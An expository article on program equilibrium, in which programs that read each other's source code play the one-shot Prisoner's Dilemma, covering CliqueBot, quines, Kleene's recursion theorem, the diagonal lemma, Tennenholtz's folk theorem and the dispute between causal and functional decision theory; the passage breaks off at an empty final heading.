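# Programs that read each other's source code: self-reference and cooperation in one-shot games

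## What game do programs play when each can read the other's code?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's source code and then outputs a move for its player. Mutual cooperation can be stable in this setting even when the players meet only once, whereas standard game theory often predicts that both will refuse to cooperate in a single meeting. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the subject's central concept in *Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 with first showing that such programs can cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the wider field open-source game theory.

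Tennenholtz built on a fact about computers that John von Neumann set out in the 1940s. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare with other files. A strategy in ordinary game theory is only a set of instructions.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners that gave it its name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry recounts. Tennenholtz has a version closer to the subject. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Opening it is the cooperative move, C, and keeping it private is defection, D. Both do better if both open their disks than if neither does, but each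 would most like to use the other's disk while keeping their own closed. With numbers attached, and player 1's payoff listed first:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so player 1 does not need to guess what player 2 will do, or even know player 2's payoffs. Game theorists say that D strictly dominates C. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2. Both players defect and get 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

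Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing their own move alone. If both defect, a player who alone switches to C gets −1 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to D and get 3 instead of 2. If only one player cooperates, that player could switch to D and get 0 instead of −1. Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they doubted that an equilibrium like mutual defection should count as its solution.

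### Submitting a program instead of a move

The program game uses this table as its base game. Player 1 submits a program A and player 2 submits a program B, without seeing each other's programs. A then runs with B's source code as its input, and B runs with A's. A(B) denotes the move that A outputs when it reads B. Player 1 receives u₁(A(B), B(A)) and player 2 receives u₂(A(B), B(A)), where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs in the table. The two moves take effect simultaneously, as in an ordinary one-shot game.

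A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program alone. For player 1 the condition is that, for every alternative program A′,

u₁(A′(B), B(A′)) ≤ u₁(A(B), B(A)),

and player 2 faces the matching condition. A′ occurs twice on the left-hand side, and almost everything in the subject comes from that second occurrence. When player 1 swaps A for A′, player 1's own move may change, but so does the text that B reads, and with it perhaps B's move. The dominance argument compared C with D while holding the opponent's move fixed. Here player 1 can hold only the opponent's program fixed.

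Being able to read the other program's code makes no difference if the programs ignore it. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D, whatever their input. When they play each other, the player who submitted CooperateBot gets −1 and the other gets 3. If these are the only two programs available, the program game has the same payoff table as above with new labels, and defection still dominates. Adding a program that loops ten times and then cooperates changes nothing either, as Oesterheld remarks in Filan's interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

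Suppose player 2 submits a program that does use its input, in a silly way that Oesterheld also mentions. It cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a" and defects otherwise. Against this program, a DefectBot whose fifth character is an "a" earns 3, and one without the "a" earns 0, even though both always defect. A program that always cooperates and has the "a" earns 2, which is more than the second DefectBot earns, so defecting is no longer the better choice against every program the other player could submit.

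The best reply to the fifth-character program has the "a" and defects, which leaves player 2 with −1. Player 2 would then have done better with DefectBot, so no program equilibrium contains the fifth-character program. For cooperation to be stable, a program has to respond to something in the opponent's code that the opponent cannot keep while defecting. The oldest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

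Access to source code adds equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains one. No program can earn more than 0 against DefectBot, so if one player submits DefectBot, the other can do no better than to submit it too. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove more generally that if a pair of definite moves is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the two programs that always play those moves are a program equilibrium.

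### Programs that never halt, and programs that toss coins

Some programs run forever. If A begins by running B, and B begins by running A, both may run forever without outputting a move, which leaves the payoffs above undefined. Each version of the theory needs a rule for this case. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always halt. Duclaux and colleagues restrict the players to a set of programs in which every member halts against every other. Oesterheld either assumes that programs halt or treats a failure to halt as a default move, such as D.

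*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow 2008) allows any program and discounts payoffs by running time instead. A player whose program takes t steps has their payoff multiplied by δ to the power t, for some δ slightly below 1, and a player whose program never halts gets zero. If only one program halts, its player gets the highest payoff that its move could have earned, discounted in the same way. This rule assumes that no payoff is negative, since otherwise a player could avoid a negative payoff by using a program that runs forever. The table used here contains a −1, so one would first add 1 to every entry, which gives a lone cooperator 0 and each player 1 for mutual defection. Adding a constant doesn't affect dominance or equilibrium.

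Randomness can enter through the program's output or through the player's choice of program. In Tennenholtz's model, each player picks one program, which may output a probability of cooperating. In Fortnow's model, the programs are deterministic, but players may choose at random which one to submit. Payoffs are then averages. For example, a program that cooperates half the time against CooperateBot earns 2 or 3 with equal chance, for an average of 2.5, while CooperateBot's player averages 0.5. The choice of model also affects what a reader of the code can learn, because a deterministic program's code and input determine its move, while a randomized program's code and input determine only the probability of each move. Oesterheld therefore models a randomized program as a deterministic one with an extra input, a string of random bits that the opponent does not see in advance.

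### Repeated play, promises, and moving second

The best-known way to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to play it many times. In the early 1980s, Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which programs played each other for hundreds of rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. These programs had access to each other's past moves but not each other's code, and their cooperation depended on later rounds in which a player could punish a defection. If everyone knows which round is the last, standard theory predicts that both players will defect in it. They will then also defect in the round before, since nothing they do there can change what happens in the last one, and so on back to the start. A program game has only one round, but a program can still respond to a defection in that round because it reads the code that will produce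 it.

Promises fail for a different reason. If both players announce that they will cooperate if the other does, the payoffs stay the same, and each still gains 1 by defecting. For every theory in which players can see one another's intentions, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem of why we should expect someone to carry out an intention when they would benefit from ignoring it. A player who has submitted a program cannot reconsider later, and in that respect the program resembles a binding contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who commit to matching a competitor's price, and notes that parties to a legal contract each bind themselves on condition that the other does.

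Seeing the other player's move does not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. The farmer whose corn is ripe today would gain from help now in exchange for help tomorrow, but once his harvest is in, he has nothing to gain by returning the favour. With the payoffs above, the second player gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting after C, and 0 instead of −1 by defecting after D. The first player foresees this and defects as well.

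It would help if the second player published a binding rule before the first one moved. If the rule is "I will copy you", the first player gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and so cooperates. The problem is harder when both players have rules that depend on each other. If one player's rule is to copy the other and the other's is to do the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both. If both rules are to copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. Writing the rules as programs removes this ambiguity, because two deterministic programs either output definite moves or run on without an answer, but the result can still be hard to work out.

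### What a program can prove about another

Many programs in this literature look for a proof of what the opponent will do. A formal proof system has a precise language, axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from earlier ones. A proof is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from previous lines by a rule, so a program can check it line by line. The system is usually Peano Arithmetic, which is about whole numbers. It can also express facts about programs, because any program can be encoded as a number and its computation as arithmetic. "B outputs C when it reads A" then becomes a statement that might have a proof. Critch and colleagues describe the crudest way to find one, which is to go through every string of characters up to a chosen length in alphabetical order and run the proof checker on each. In a sound system, everything provable is true, so if a program finds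 a proof that its opponent cooperates, the opponent does cooperate. But a true statement may have no proof, or none short enough for the search to find. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a search limited to 10 characters cannot establish even that DefectBot defects, while a limit of a billion characters (some 200,000 pages) is ample.

### Is it still a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Everything so far assumes that the code each program reads is the code its opponent runs. Without this assumption, a player could display the code of a cooperative program, run DefectBot instead, and get a payoff of 3 against any opponent deceived into cooperating. Displayed code would then be no more reliable than a promise. Even an accurate copy of the code is not quite enough, because the same code can behave differently on a machine that interprets it differently.

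Critics have concluded that the program game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it needs a trusted party to vouch for the code and the Prisoner's Dilemma has none. In their view, people who report that programs cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma have solved a different game.

The objection is correct about the base game. If two players choose between C and D without seeing each other's code, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But letting programs read each other's code is a narrower change than the objection suggests. A court that fines defectors changes the payoffs until defecting is no longer the better choice. The program game leaves the payoffs as they were, and whoever vouches for the code does not have to punish anyone or even know which move is the cooperative one.

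The main reply is that players who know nothing about each other's reasoning are a special case too. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out that interacting agents normally have some information about each other, and they treat full access to source code as the limiting case and a reasonable place to start. Critch and colleagues have institutions in mind as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. Duclaux and colleagues formalize the point with a model in which each program receives only a belief about its opponent's code. The model is the program game if the belief is always exactly right, and it reduces to the base game if the belief carries no information.

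That is a good reason to study the program game, but it does not explain how to build the trusted exchange of code. LaVictoire and colleagues list the perfectly reliable exchange among the most artificial features of the setup. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

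## Why is this different from a chess engine choosing a move?

A chess engine also faces an opponent whose choice depends on its own, and that opponent is often another program predicting the engine's next move. Engines handle this without reading anyone's source code or proving anything about themselves. But when a program uses the natural version of their method against an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs defect. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a mistake.

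### Minimax

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) sets out the classic method, minimax. The engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth with a formula that mostly counts pieces, giving the king so much weight that checkmate outweighs everything else. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions one move later if the engine is to move, or the lowest if the opponent is.

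Suppose the engine has two moves, a and b, the opponent has two replies to each, and the search stops after those replies. Higher scores are better for the engine.

| | First reply | Second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move a** | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| **Move b** | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Minimax picks b. Move a could lead to a 6, but only if the opponent overlooks the reply that scores −4. With b the engine gets at least 1, and it gets 3 if the opponent plays badly. Assuming the worst is a sensible prediction because chess is a zero-sum game, so the opponent's best reply is the worst one for the engine. If the engine has already scored b at 1 and then finds the −4 reply to a, it can drop a without scoring any other replies.

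In *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (2012), the pseudonymous writer orthonormal defines a decision theory as an algorithm that takes in an agent's knowledge and goals and returns an action. The first example is a chess program. A commenter objected that a decision theory isn't an algorithm, since the ideal rule for chess requires searching the full game tree, which is infeasible. That seems right. Shannon's engine approximates the ideal rule, and a faster computer would approximate it better. But the Prisoner's Dilemma has only four outcomes, so if a program goes wrong there, the fault must be in its rule, and more computing power won't help.

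### Why the search comes to an end

Let P be a position and m a legal move. The rules of chess determine next(P, m), the position after the move, and this doesn't depend on how the engine chooses its moves. The engine can therefore change m while keeping P fixed, and work out the result of each legal move, even one it will never play.

The opponent then responds to the board. If two engines with different code both play b, the opponent faces the same position and has the same possible replies. An opponent that had read the engine's code might predict its later moves and set traps. But it could still only make legal moves, and minimax already accounts for the worst of those, up to its search depth.

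An engine can even model an opponent that models the engine. Write V(P) for the value of a position P. If the engine is to move, V(P) is the largest value of V(next(P, m)) over the legal moves m, and if the opponent is to move, it is the smallest. This definition is not circular, even though V appears on both sides, because the position on the right is always one move further into the game. In a three-move search, the engine's first move depends on what the opponent would do at the second, which depends on what the engine would do at the third. The search stops there, and the engine uses the scoring formula to evaluate the resulting position. Mathematicians call such recursion well-founded, meaning that every chain of nested questions ends after finitely many steps.

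The chain of predictions ends even when a chess engine plays a copy of itself. The copy runs the same code on a later position, so predicting its move is a smaller problem than the one the engine started with. In a program game, predicting the copy is the same problem the program started with, so two programs that begin by running each other may never output a move.

### Playing an exact copy

A program can try to predict its copy without running it. The primer's sequel, *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part II* (2012), describes a program that tries to deduce the opponent's move from its code. If it succeeds, it holds that move fixed, tries each of its own moves in the payoff table, and outputs the one with the highest payoff. If it fails, it plays a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Like a chess engine, this program compares its own moves while changing nothing else.

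Suppose two copies of this program meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection dominates, so if the program deduced that its copy cooperates, it would defect. Its copy would do the same, making the deduction false, so a program that reasons soundly can't deduce this. If it deduces that its copy defects, it defects too. If it deduces nothing, it plays the equilibrium move, which is also to defect. Both copies therefore defect and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

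Assigning probabilities to the copy's move doesn't help. If the program assigns probability p to its copy cooperating, the expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3p for defecting, so defecting comes out ahead by 1 whatever p is. When p is one half, the calculation gives 1.5 for defecting and 0.5 for cooperating, but a deterministic program playing its copy would get 0 for defecting and 2 for cooperating.

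### What has to change for the move to change

In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Nate Soares describes a version of the game in which a player and the player's clone each decide whether to give away a token that is worth more to the other. Causal decision theory compares the options by replacing the player's decision with a constant, "always give" or "always keep", while leaving the clone's decision unchanged. Soares traces the problem to this replacement, which ignores the fact that the two decisions must be the same.

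The problem is easier to pin down in a program game, where the opponent's move is B(A) and A is a program's whole text, not its move. A deterministic program's text and input determine its output, so its move can't change from D to C while everything else stays the same. For the move to be different, either the program's own text or its opponent's must be different, and the consequences depend on which one it is.

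Two copies of CooperateBot cooperate with each other, and so do two copies of CliqueBot. In each case, we can ask what player 1 would get by defecting instead.

| What changes | Two CooperateBots | Two CliqueBots |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's move, but no text | 3 (impossible) | 3 (impossible) |
| Player 1's text alone, to DefectBot | 3 | 0 |
| Both texts, to DefectBot | 0 | 0 |

Holding the copy's move fixed gives 3 in both cases, but only by assuming something that can't happen. Suppose instead that a player can replace one of the two texts. If the programs are CooperateBots, 3 happens to be the right answer, because CooperateBot ignores what it reads. If they are CliqueBots, the right answer is 0, because the remaining CliqueBot no longer finds a match. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* raises a similar question about elections. When you ask what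 happens if you don't vote, should you suppose that only your vote changes, or that everyone sufficiently similar to you stays at home too?

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. This rule excludes the bad argument that studying for an exam is pointless because a student who is going to pass would rather pass without the work, and one who is going to fail would rather fail without it. The argument fails because passing depends on studying. A copy's move also depends on the program's move in the sense that the two can't differ, but the dependence isn't causal, since neither run affects the other. So the dominance argument for defecting against a copy is sound only if causal independence is enough to satisfy the rule.

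### The argument for cooperating with a copy

The argument on the other side goes like this:

1. The copies are deterministic and receive the same input, so they output the same move.
2. Therefore only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur.
3. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, and mutual defection pays each 0.
4. A program should output the move that belongs to the best outcome that can occur.

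So the program should cooperate.

This argument is older than the work on source code. As LaVictoire and colleagues recount, Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. In Howard's 1988 version, the players are like two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning superrationality, and held that knowing the other player has similar abilities is enough to justify it. The premise that similar players will decide alike is shaky for people, since two equally able people can easily decide differently, but it is true of two runs of one deterministic program on the same input.

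Whether two copies of a program make the same move depends on the setup. In orthonormal's version of the game, each program also receives its player number, 1 or 2. Someone could then write a program that cooperates as player 1 and defects as player 2, so two copies of it would make different moves. Copies that randomize independently can also make different moves, but with the payoffs used here, randomizing doesn't improve on always cooperating. If each copy cooperates with probability q, each player's average payoff is 2q² − q(1 − q) + 3q(1 − q), which simplifies to 2q and is highest when q = 1.

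The last step of the argument needs more care, because a correlation between an act and a good outcome is not by itself a reason to act. Soares imagines a fortune teller who can reliably read destinies from palms. Most people with promising palms do well, so someone might pay a surgeon for a better palm. Suppose a good destiny is worth $100, a bad one is worth $10, the two are equally likely, and surgery costs $10. Surgery then lowers the expected payoff from $55 to $45, because it changes the palm but not the destiny.

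The link between two copies is tighter than the one between palm and destiny, which surgery breaks. Nothing the program could do would make its output differ from its copy's, because both are the value of the same function at the same input. People who favour cooperation think this is reason enough to count the copy's move as part of what the program decides.

### The reply from causal decision theory

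Causal decision theory avoids the palm-reading mistake by counting only what an act causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry describes it as taking the dependence of outcomes on acts to be causal and not merely evidential. A causal decision theorist can agree that copies always make the same move and that mutual cooperation is better, and still deny that the program should cooperate. By the time the program runs, both texts are on their machines, and neither run can affect the other. Defecting therefore earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so on this view two copies that both defect have each done the best they could given the other's move.

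Schwarz takes this position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares that recommends cooperating with one's twin. He grants that two irrational twins would do better than two rational ones, but notes that decision theorists have long accepted that irrationality sometimes leads to better outcomes. He calls the recommendation to cooperate insane, though he concedes, when discussing a parallel case of blackmail, that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises. Someone can still hold his position when the players exchange source code. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, Binmore suggested as early as 1987 that machines could exchange their code before a game, but rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

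The same dispute appears in the comments on orthonormal's primer. One commenter found the dominance reasoning impeccable and thought it crazy to choose an act that is guaranteed to be worse. orthonormal answered that the reasoning is impeccable only if the decisions are independent, just as certain theorems in probability hold only for independent variables. The commenter said it would be better still to defect against near-copies that cooperate. Others pointed out that this isn't possible, because if you defect against your copies, they defect too.

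A different commenter saw no need for a new theory. Causal decision theory already handles chess, where one's move clearly influences the opponent's reply, so the commenter suggested drawing an arrow from the program's decision to its copy's decision and calculating as usual. orthonormal agreed that everyone knows which arrows to draw in this example, but wanted a general theory that would give only the right arrows in harder problems. I'd add that this arrow would mean something different from the one in chess, where a move influences the opponent through the board.

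Schwarz would change the players' preferences instead. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, each wants the largest total payoff. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating then beats defecting by 2 whatever the other twin does, so causal decision theory recommends it. But a program with these preferences also cooperates with DefectBot, which leaves its player with −1. CliqueBot avoids this loss because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

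### Choosing a program and choosing a move

Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate the programmer's choice of a program from the running program's choice of a move. In *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I* (2012), orthonormal describes a tournament in which a programmer's entry may meet exact copies of itself. The programmer keeps only the prizes that the original wins, and the program can't detect whether it is the original. In each such meeting, the programmer earns 2 if the code cooperates with itself and 0 if it defects. The programmer's choice of code causes both moves, so under causal decision theory the programmer should submit code that cooperates with itself.

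Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask what an engineer should build, but denies that the answer shows what the agent should choose. He adds that the best design depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents of a particular design. A commenter on the primer went further and argued that the real game is choosing a strategy, and that causal decision theory handles that choice perfectly well.

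In the program game, unlike in orthonormal's tournament, each player writes a text and could change it alone, even if both happen to submit the same one. Two CooperateBots are copies and both cooperate, but they are not a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 instead of 2. Two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, because the same switch reduces the player's payoff to 0. A player who submits CooperateBot in the hope that the other player reasons the same way is relying again on the argument from Howard's two students, but the players are not copies of each other, even if their programs are.

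Program equilibrium is therefore about which source code the players choose, and a causal decision theorist can accept every theorem about it without first settling whether a running program ought to cooperate with its copy.

That question also arises for agents that nobody designed. In the comments on the primer, the defender of causal decision theory blamed a badly designed agent's losses on whatever process had created it. Another commenter replied that humans evolved from things that were not agents, so there may have been no earlier choice to blame. This commenter wrote that an agent can't control what its source code is but does control what the code does. The defender thought this was contradictory, because a deterministic agent's code already determines what it does. The reply was that the agent is the code, so when the code determines the behaviour, the agent has decided it. They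 were discussing an agent whose choice someone had predicted before the agent existed, but the same points apply to copies.

The programmer also faces a practical problem. CliqueBot has its answer to a single game written into it, but a program for games that its programmer can't foresee needs a general way to evaluate moves, and holding the opponent's move fixed fails against copies. Part II of orthonormal's analysis tries adding an exception to that rule: in a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperate if the opponent's code is identical. orthonormal calls this ad hoc because it offers no guidance for three-player games and misses many other programs that would have cooperated in return. Assuming each move in turn and deducing the consequences looks more general, but it requires the program to prove things about its own output, which raises other difficulties. Even the simple exception takes some work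 to program, because each program is given only its opponent's source code and needs its own as well to check for a match.

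## How can a program refer to its own source code, and what does comparing code achieve?

A program can refer to its own source code by quoting part of itself and computing the rest from that part. It cannot quote its entire source code, because a program is always longer than the text it quotes, and pasting in the longer version makes the program longer still.

### A text that reproduces itself

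This works even in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows this instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the instruction letter for letter. The quoted words are only half of the instruction, but writing them both ways produces the unquoted half and the quoted half.

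A quine is a program that does the same. Here is one in Python:

```
t = 't = {!r}\nprint(t.format(t))'
print(t.format(t))
```

The first line stores a template under the name t. The template is the text of the whole program, with \n for the line break and a gap, {!r}, where the template itself should go. The command t.format(t) fills that gap with a quoted copy of t. The output is then "t = " and the quoted template, which make up the first line, followed by the second line, so it matches the whole program.

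A program can also keep this text in a variable and use it in other ways, such as comparing it with another file. The programmer can add any further instructions, as long as the template contains them too.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a program that recognises itself in this way, first in English and then in BASIC. The BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, followed by the same 18 lines as DATA statements, which only store text, and a final END. It reads another program line by line and goes through its own stored lines twice, comparing them first with the other program's instructions and then with that program's DATA statements. If everything matches, it prints "Same Program".

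### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that any computation can use this trick. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, states the theorem roughly as follows. For every computable function f with two inputs, there is a program e such that, for every input x,

e(x) = f(e, x).

The equation means that either both sides have the same value or neither has one. On the right-hand side, e is the program's own text. So if you can write a program that does a job when given its own source code along with the input, you can also write one that does the job from the input alone.

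The proof needs an operation, call it fill, that turns a two-input program p into a one-input program. The program fill(p) contains p's text as a quotation, and on input x it runs p on the pair (p, x). Then:

1. Let v be the program that, given p and x, works out the text of fill(p) and outputs f(fill(p), x).
2. Let e be fill(v).
3. By the definition of fill, e(x) = v(v, x).
4. By the definition of v, v(v, x) = f(fill(v), x).
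5. Since fill(v) is e, it follows that e(x) = f(e, x).

Here v is the template, and step 2 fills its gap with v's own quoted text. The program e is finite because it consists of v's text and a few instructions for running it. The theorem gives a quine if f(e, x) is e, and CliqueBot if f(e, x) is C when x equals e and D otherwise.

### Sentences about themselves

Peano Arithmetic has no quotation marks, so logicians give every formula a number, called its Gödel number after Kurt Gödel, and use that number to quote it. A variable in a formula, such as the x in "x is even", is like the gap in a template. To fill the gap with the formula's own quotation, we replace x with the formula's Gödel number.

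The diagonal lemma says that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence S such that Peano Arithmetic proves

S ↔ F(⌜S⌝),

where ⌜S⌝ is the Gödel number of S. To find S, take the formula with number n, replace its variable with n, and let d(n) be the Gödel number of the resulting sentence. A program can compute d, so Peano Arithmetic can express d and prove each of its values. Now let G(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let g be its number, and let S be the sentence G(g). By definition S is F(d(g)). But d(g) is the number of the sentence we get by putting g into formula number g, and that sentence is S. So S is equivalent to F(⌜S⌝), and Peano Arithmetic can prove it by calculating d(g).

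| | Text with a gap | What fills the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quine** | the template t | t in quotation marks | the program's own text |
| **Recursion theorem** | the program v | v's text | e = fill(v) |
| **Diagonal lemma** | the formula G(x) | g, the number of G | S = G(g) |

In Gödel's own example, F(x) is "sentence number x has no proof", which gives a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable. LaVictoire and colleagues use the lemma to treat programs as formulas, where X cooperates with Y if X becomes true when Y's Gödel number replaces the variable in X. The lemma guarantees that some formula behaves like CliqueBot. It also gives them FairBot, whose definition mentions its own code, although working out what two FairBots do also requires Löb's theorem.

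### Why two CliqueBots are an equilibrium

In pseudocode, CliqueBot is short:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    me = my own source code, rebuilt as in a quine
    if opponent == me: return C
    else: return D
```

A working version in Python, with no line break after the last line, is not much longer:

```
def cliquebot(opponent):
    t = 'def cliquebot(opponent):\n    t = {!r}\n    me = t.format(t)\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
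    me = t.format(t)
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

In Tennenholtz's version, the computer holds both players' programs as files P1 and P2, so a program can test whether P1 = P2 without using a quine.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. Now let player 1 submit something else while player 2 keeps CliqueBot. The texts no longer match, so CliqueBot defects, whatever the new program does. Player 1 then gets one of the following:

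| What player 1 does instead | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|
| Submits a program that defects against CliqueBot | 0 |
| Submits a program that cooperates with CliqueBot | −1 |
| Submits a program that cooperates with probability p | −p |
| Submits a program that never halts, if the rules count this as D | 0 |
| Submits a text that is not a valid program | a heavy penalty, in Tennenholtz's model |
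| Chooses at random, submitting CliqueBot with probability r | at most 2r |

None of these gives more than 2, and the last one reaches 2 only if r is 1, which is not a deviation. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium. If the text of player 1's program differs from CliqueBot's, it can't make CliqueBot cooperate, even by analysing or running its code, because CliqueBot's move depends only on whether the texts match. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, since it cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates in return.

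The program that looked for an "a" as the fifth character lacked this protection, because an opponent could keep the "a" and defect. Howard draws the same contrast with a gene that biologists have imagined, which gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to anyone else with one. A mutant with the beard but without the generosity could exploit them. In Howard's model the label is the gene itself, so no mutant can keep the label without the gene.

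Howard points out that the two programs don't have to be identical, which answers the objection that two players with the same program might really be one individual and so not be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma at all. A small change gives two programs P and Q such that P cooperates only with Q, and Q only with P. Q can contain P's whole text as a quotation. P can't also quote Q's whole text, since each would then have to be longer than the other, but P can rebuild its own text as a quine does and work out Q's from that. As before, the two programs are a program equilibrium because each accepts only one exact text, so if either player changes anything, the other's program defects. Two copies of P defect against each other, since P cooperates only with Q.

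Howard also imagined a tournament with five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot, in which every program plays every other once. With the payoffs used here, each DefectBot scores 0. Each CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 0 against each DefectBot, for a total of 8.

### Who found it

Several people came up with CliqueBot independently. McAfee described it in the language of recursion theory in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard learned of the article only when his own was about to go to print.

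In 1987, Binmore suggested that machines could exchange their code before playing. The machines were Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and play could be "prefixed by an exchange of the players' Gödel numbers" (quoted by LaVictoire and colleagues). Binmore thought a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, so it can't just assume that they reason as it does. He compared a player who makes that assumption to a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Howard credits Binmore with the idea of players who have their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.

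An even earlier program, which J. Graaskamp entered in one of Axelrod's tournaments of repeated games, had no access to its opponent's code and tried to identify its twin from the first 56 moves. Howard's program compares source code, so it can recognize its twin before the first move.

Ariel Rubinstein included the self-recognising program in a 1998 book on bounded rationality and extended the argument to other two-player games. Tennenholtz's 2004 version allowed any number of players. Howard had called his program's strategy MIRROR. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself.

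### Which payoffs can programs sustain?

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, which makes mutual cooperation stable. Tennenholtz proved that the same kind of response can support many other outcomes in any game with finitely many players and moves. His result is a folk theorem, like older results about repeated games, where players punish deviations in later rounds.

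The theorem uses two definitions:

- A set of payoffs, one for each player, is **feasible** if the players can produce it on average when each randomizes independently of the others.
- A player's **minimax value** is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player, assuming the player makes the best possible reply. In a two-player game, this is also the most that a player can guarantee itself.

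Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax value. Tennenholtz proved that payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if they are feasible and individually rational.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can hurt the other most by defecting, and the best reply to defection earns 0, so both players' minimax values are 0. If player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their average payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

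Take an unequal pair of payoffs, 2.5 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. Solving 3q − p = 2.5 and 3p − q = 0.5 gives p = ½ and q = 1, so player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates half the time. Two programs that did this regardless of their input would not be stable. Player 1 could switch to DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2.5, and player 2 could do the same and get 1.5 instead of 0.5. So both players submit this text instead, and the computer tells each copy which player it is playing for:

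```
Split(opponent, player_number):
    if opponent != my own source code: return D
    if player_number == 1: return C with probability 1/2, otherwise D
    if player_number == 2: return C
```

If either player changes anything in their program, the other player's program defects. The player who made the change then gets at most 0, instead of 2.5 for player 1 or 0.5 for player 2. Player 2 may think the split is unfair but can't improve on it alone. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many stable splits the players will choose, or how they would agree on one.

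In the general construction, the program likewise compares its own text with each of the other programs. It stores each player's part in the plan and, for each possible deviator, what every other player should do to hold that deviator to its minimax value. At the first mismatch it plays the stored punishment; otherwise it plays its part in the plan. A player who deviates alone gets at most its minimax value, which is no more than it would have got under the plan.

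Conversely, program equilibria cannot produce any other payoffs. Each program outputs its own probabilities and the randomization is independent, so the payoffs are feasible by definition. In a two-player game, either player could also submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixture of moves with the highest guaranteed expected payoff, so no equilibrium can give a player less than that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this program is DefectBot, which guarantees 0.

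### Sharing a coin

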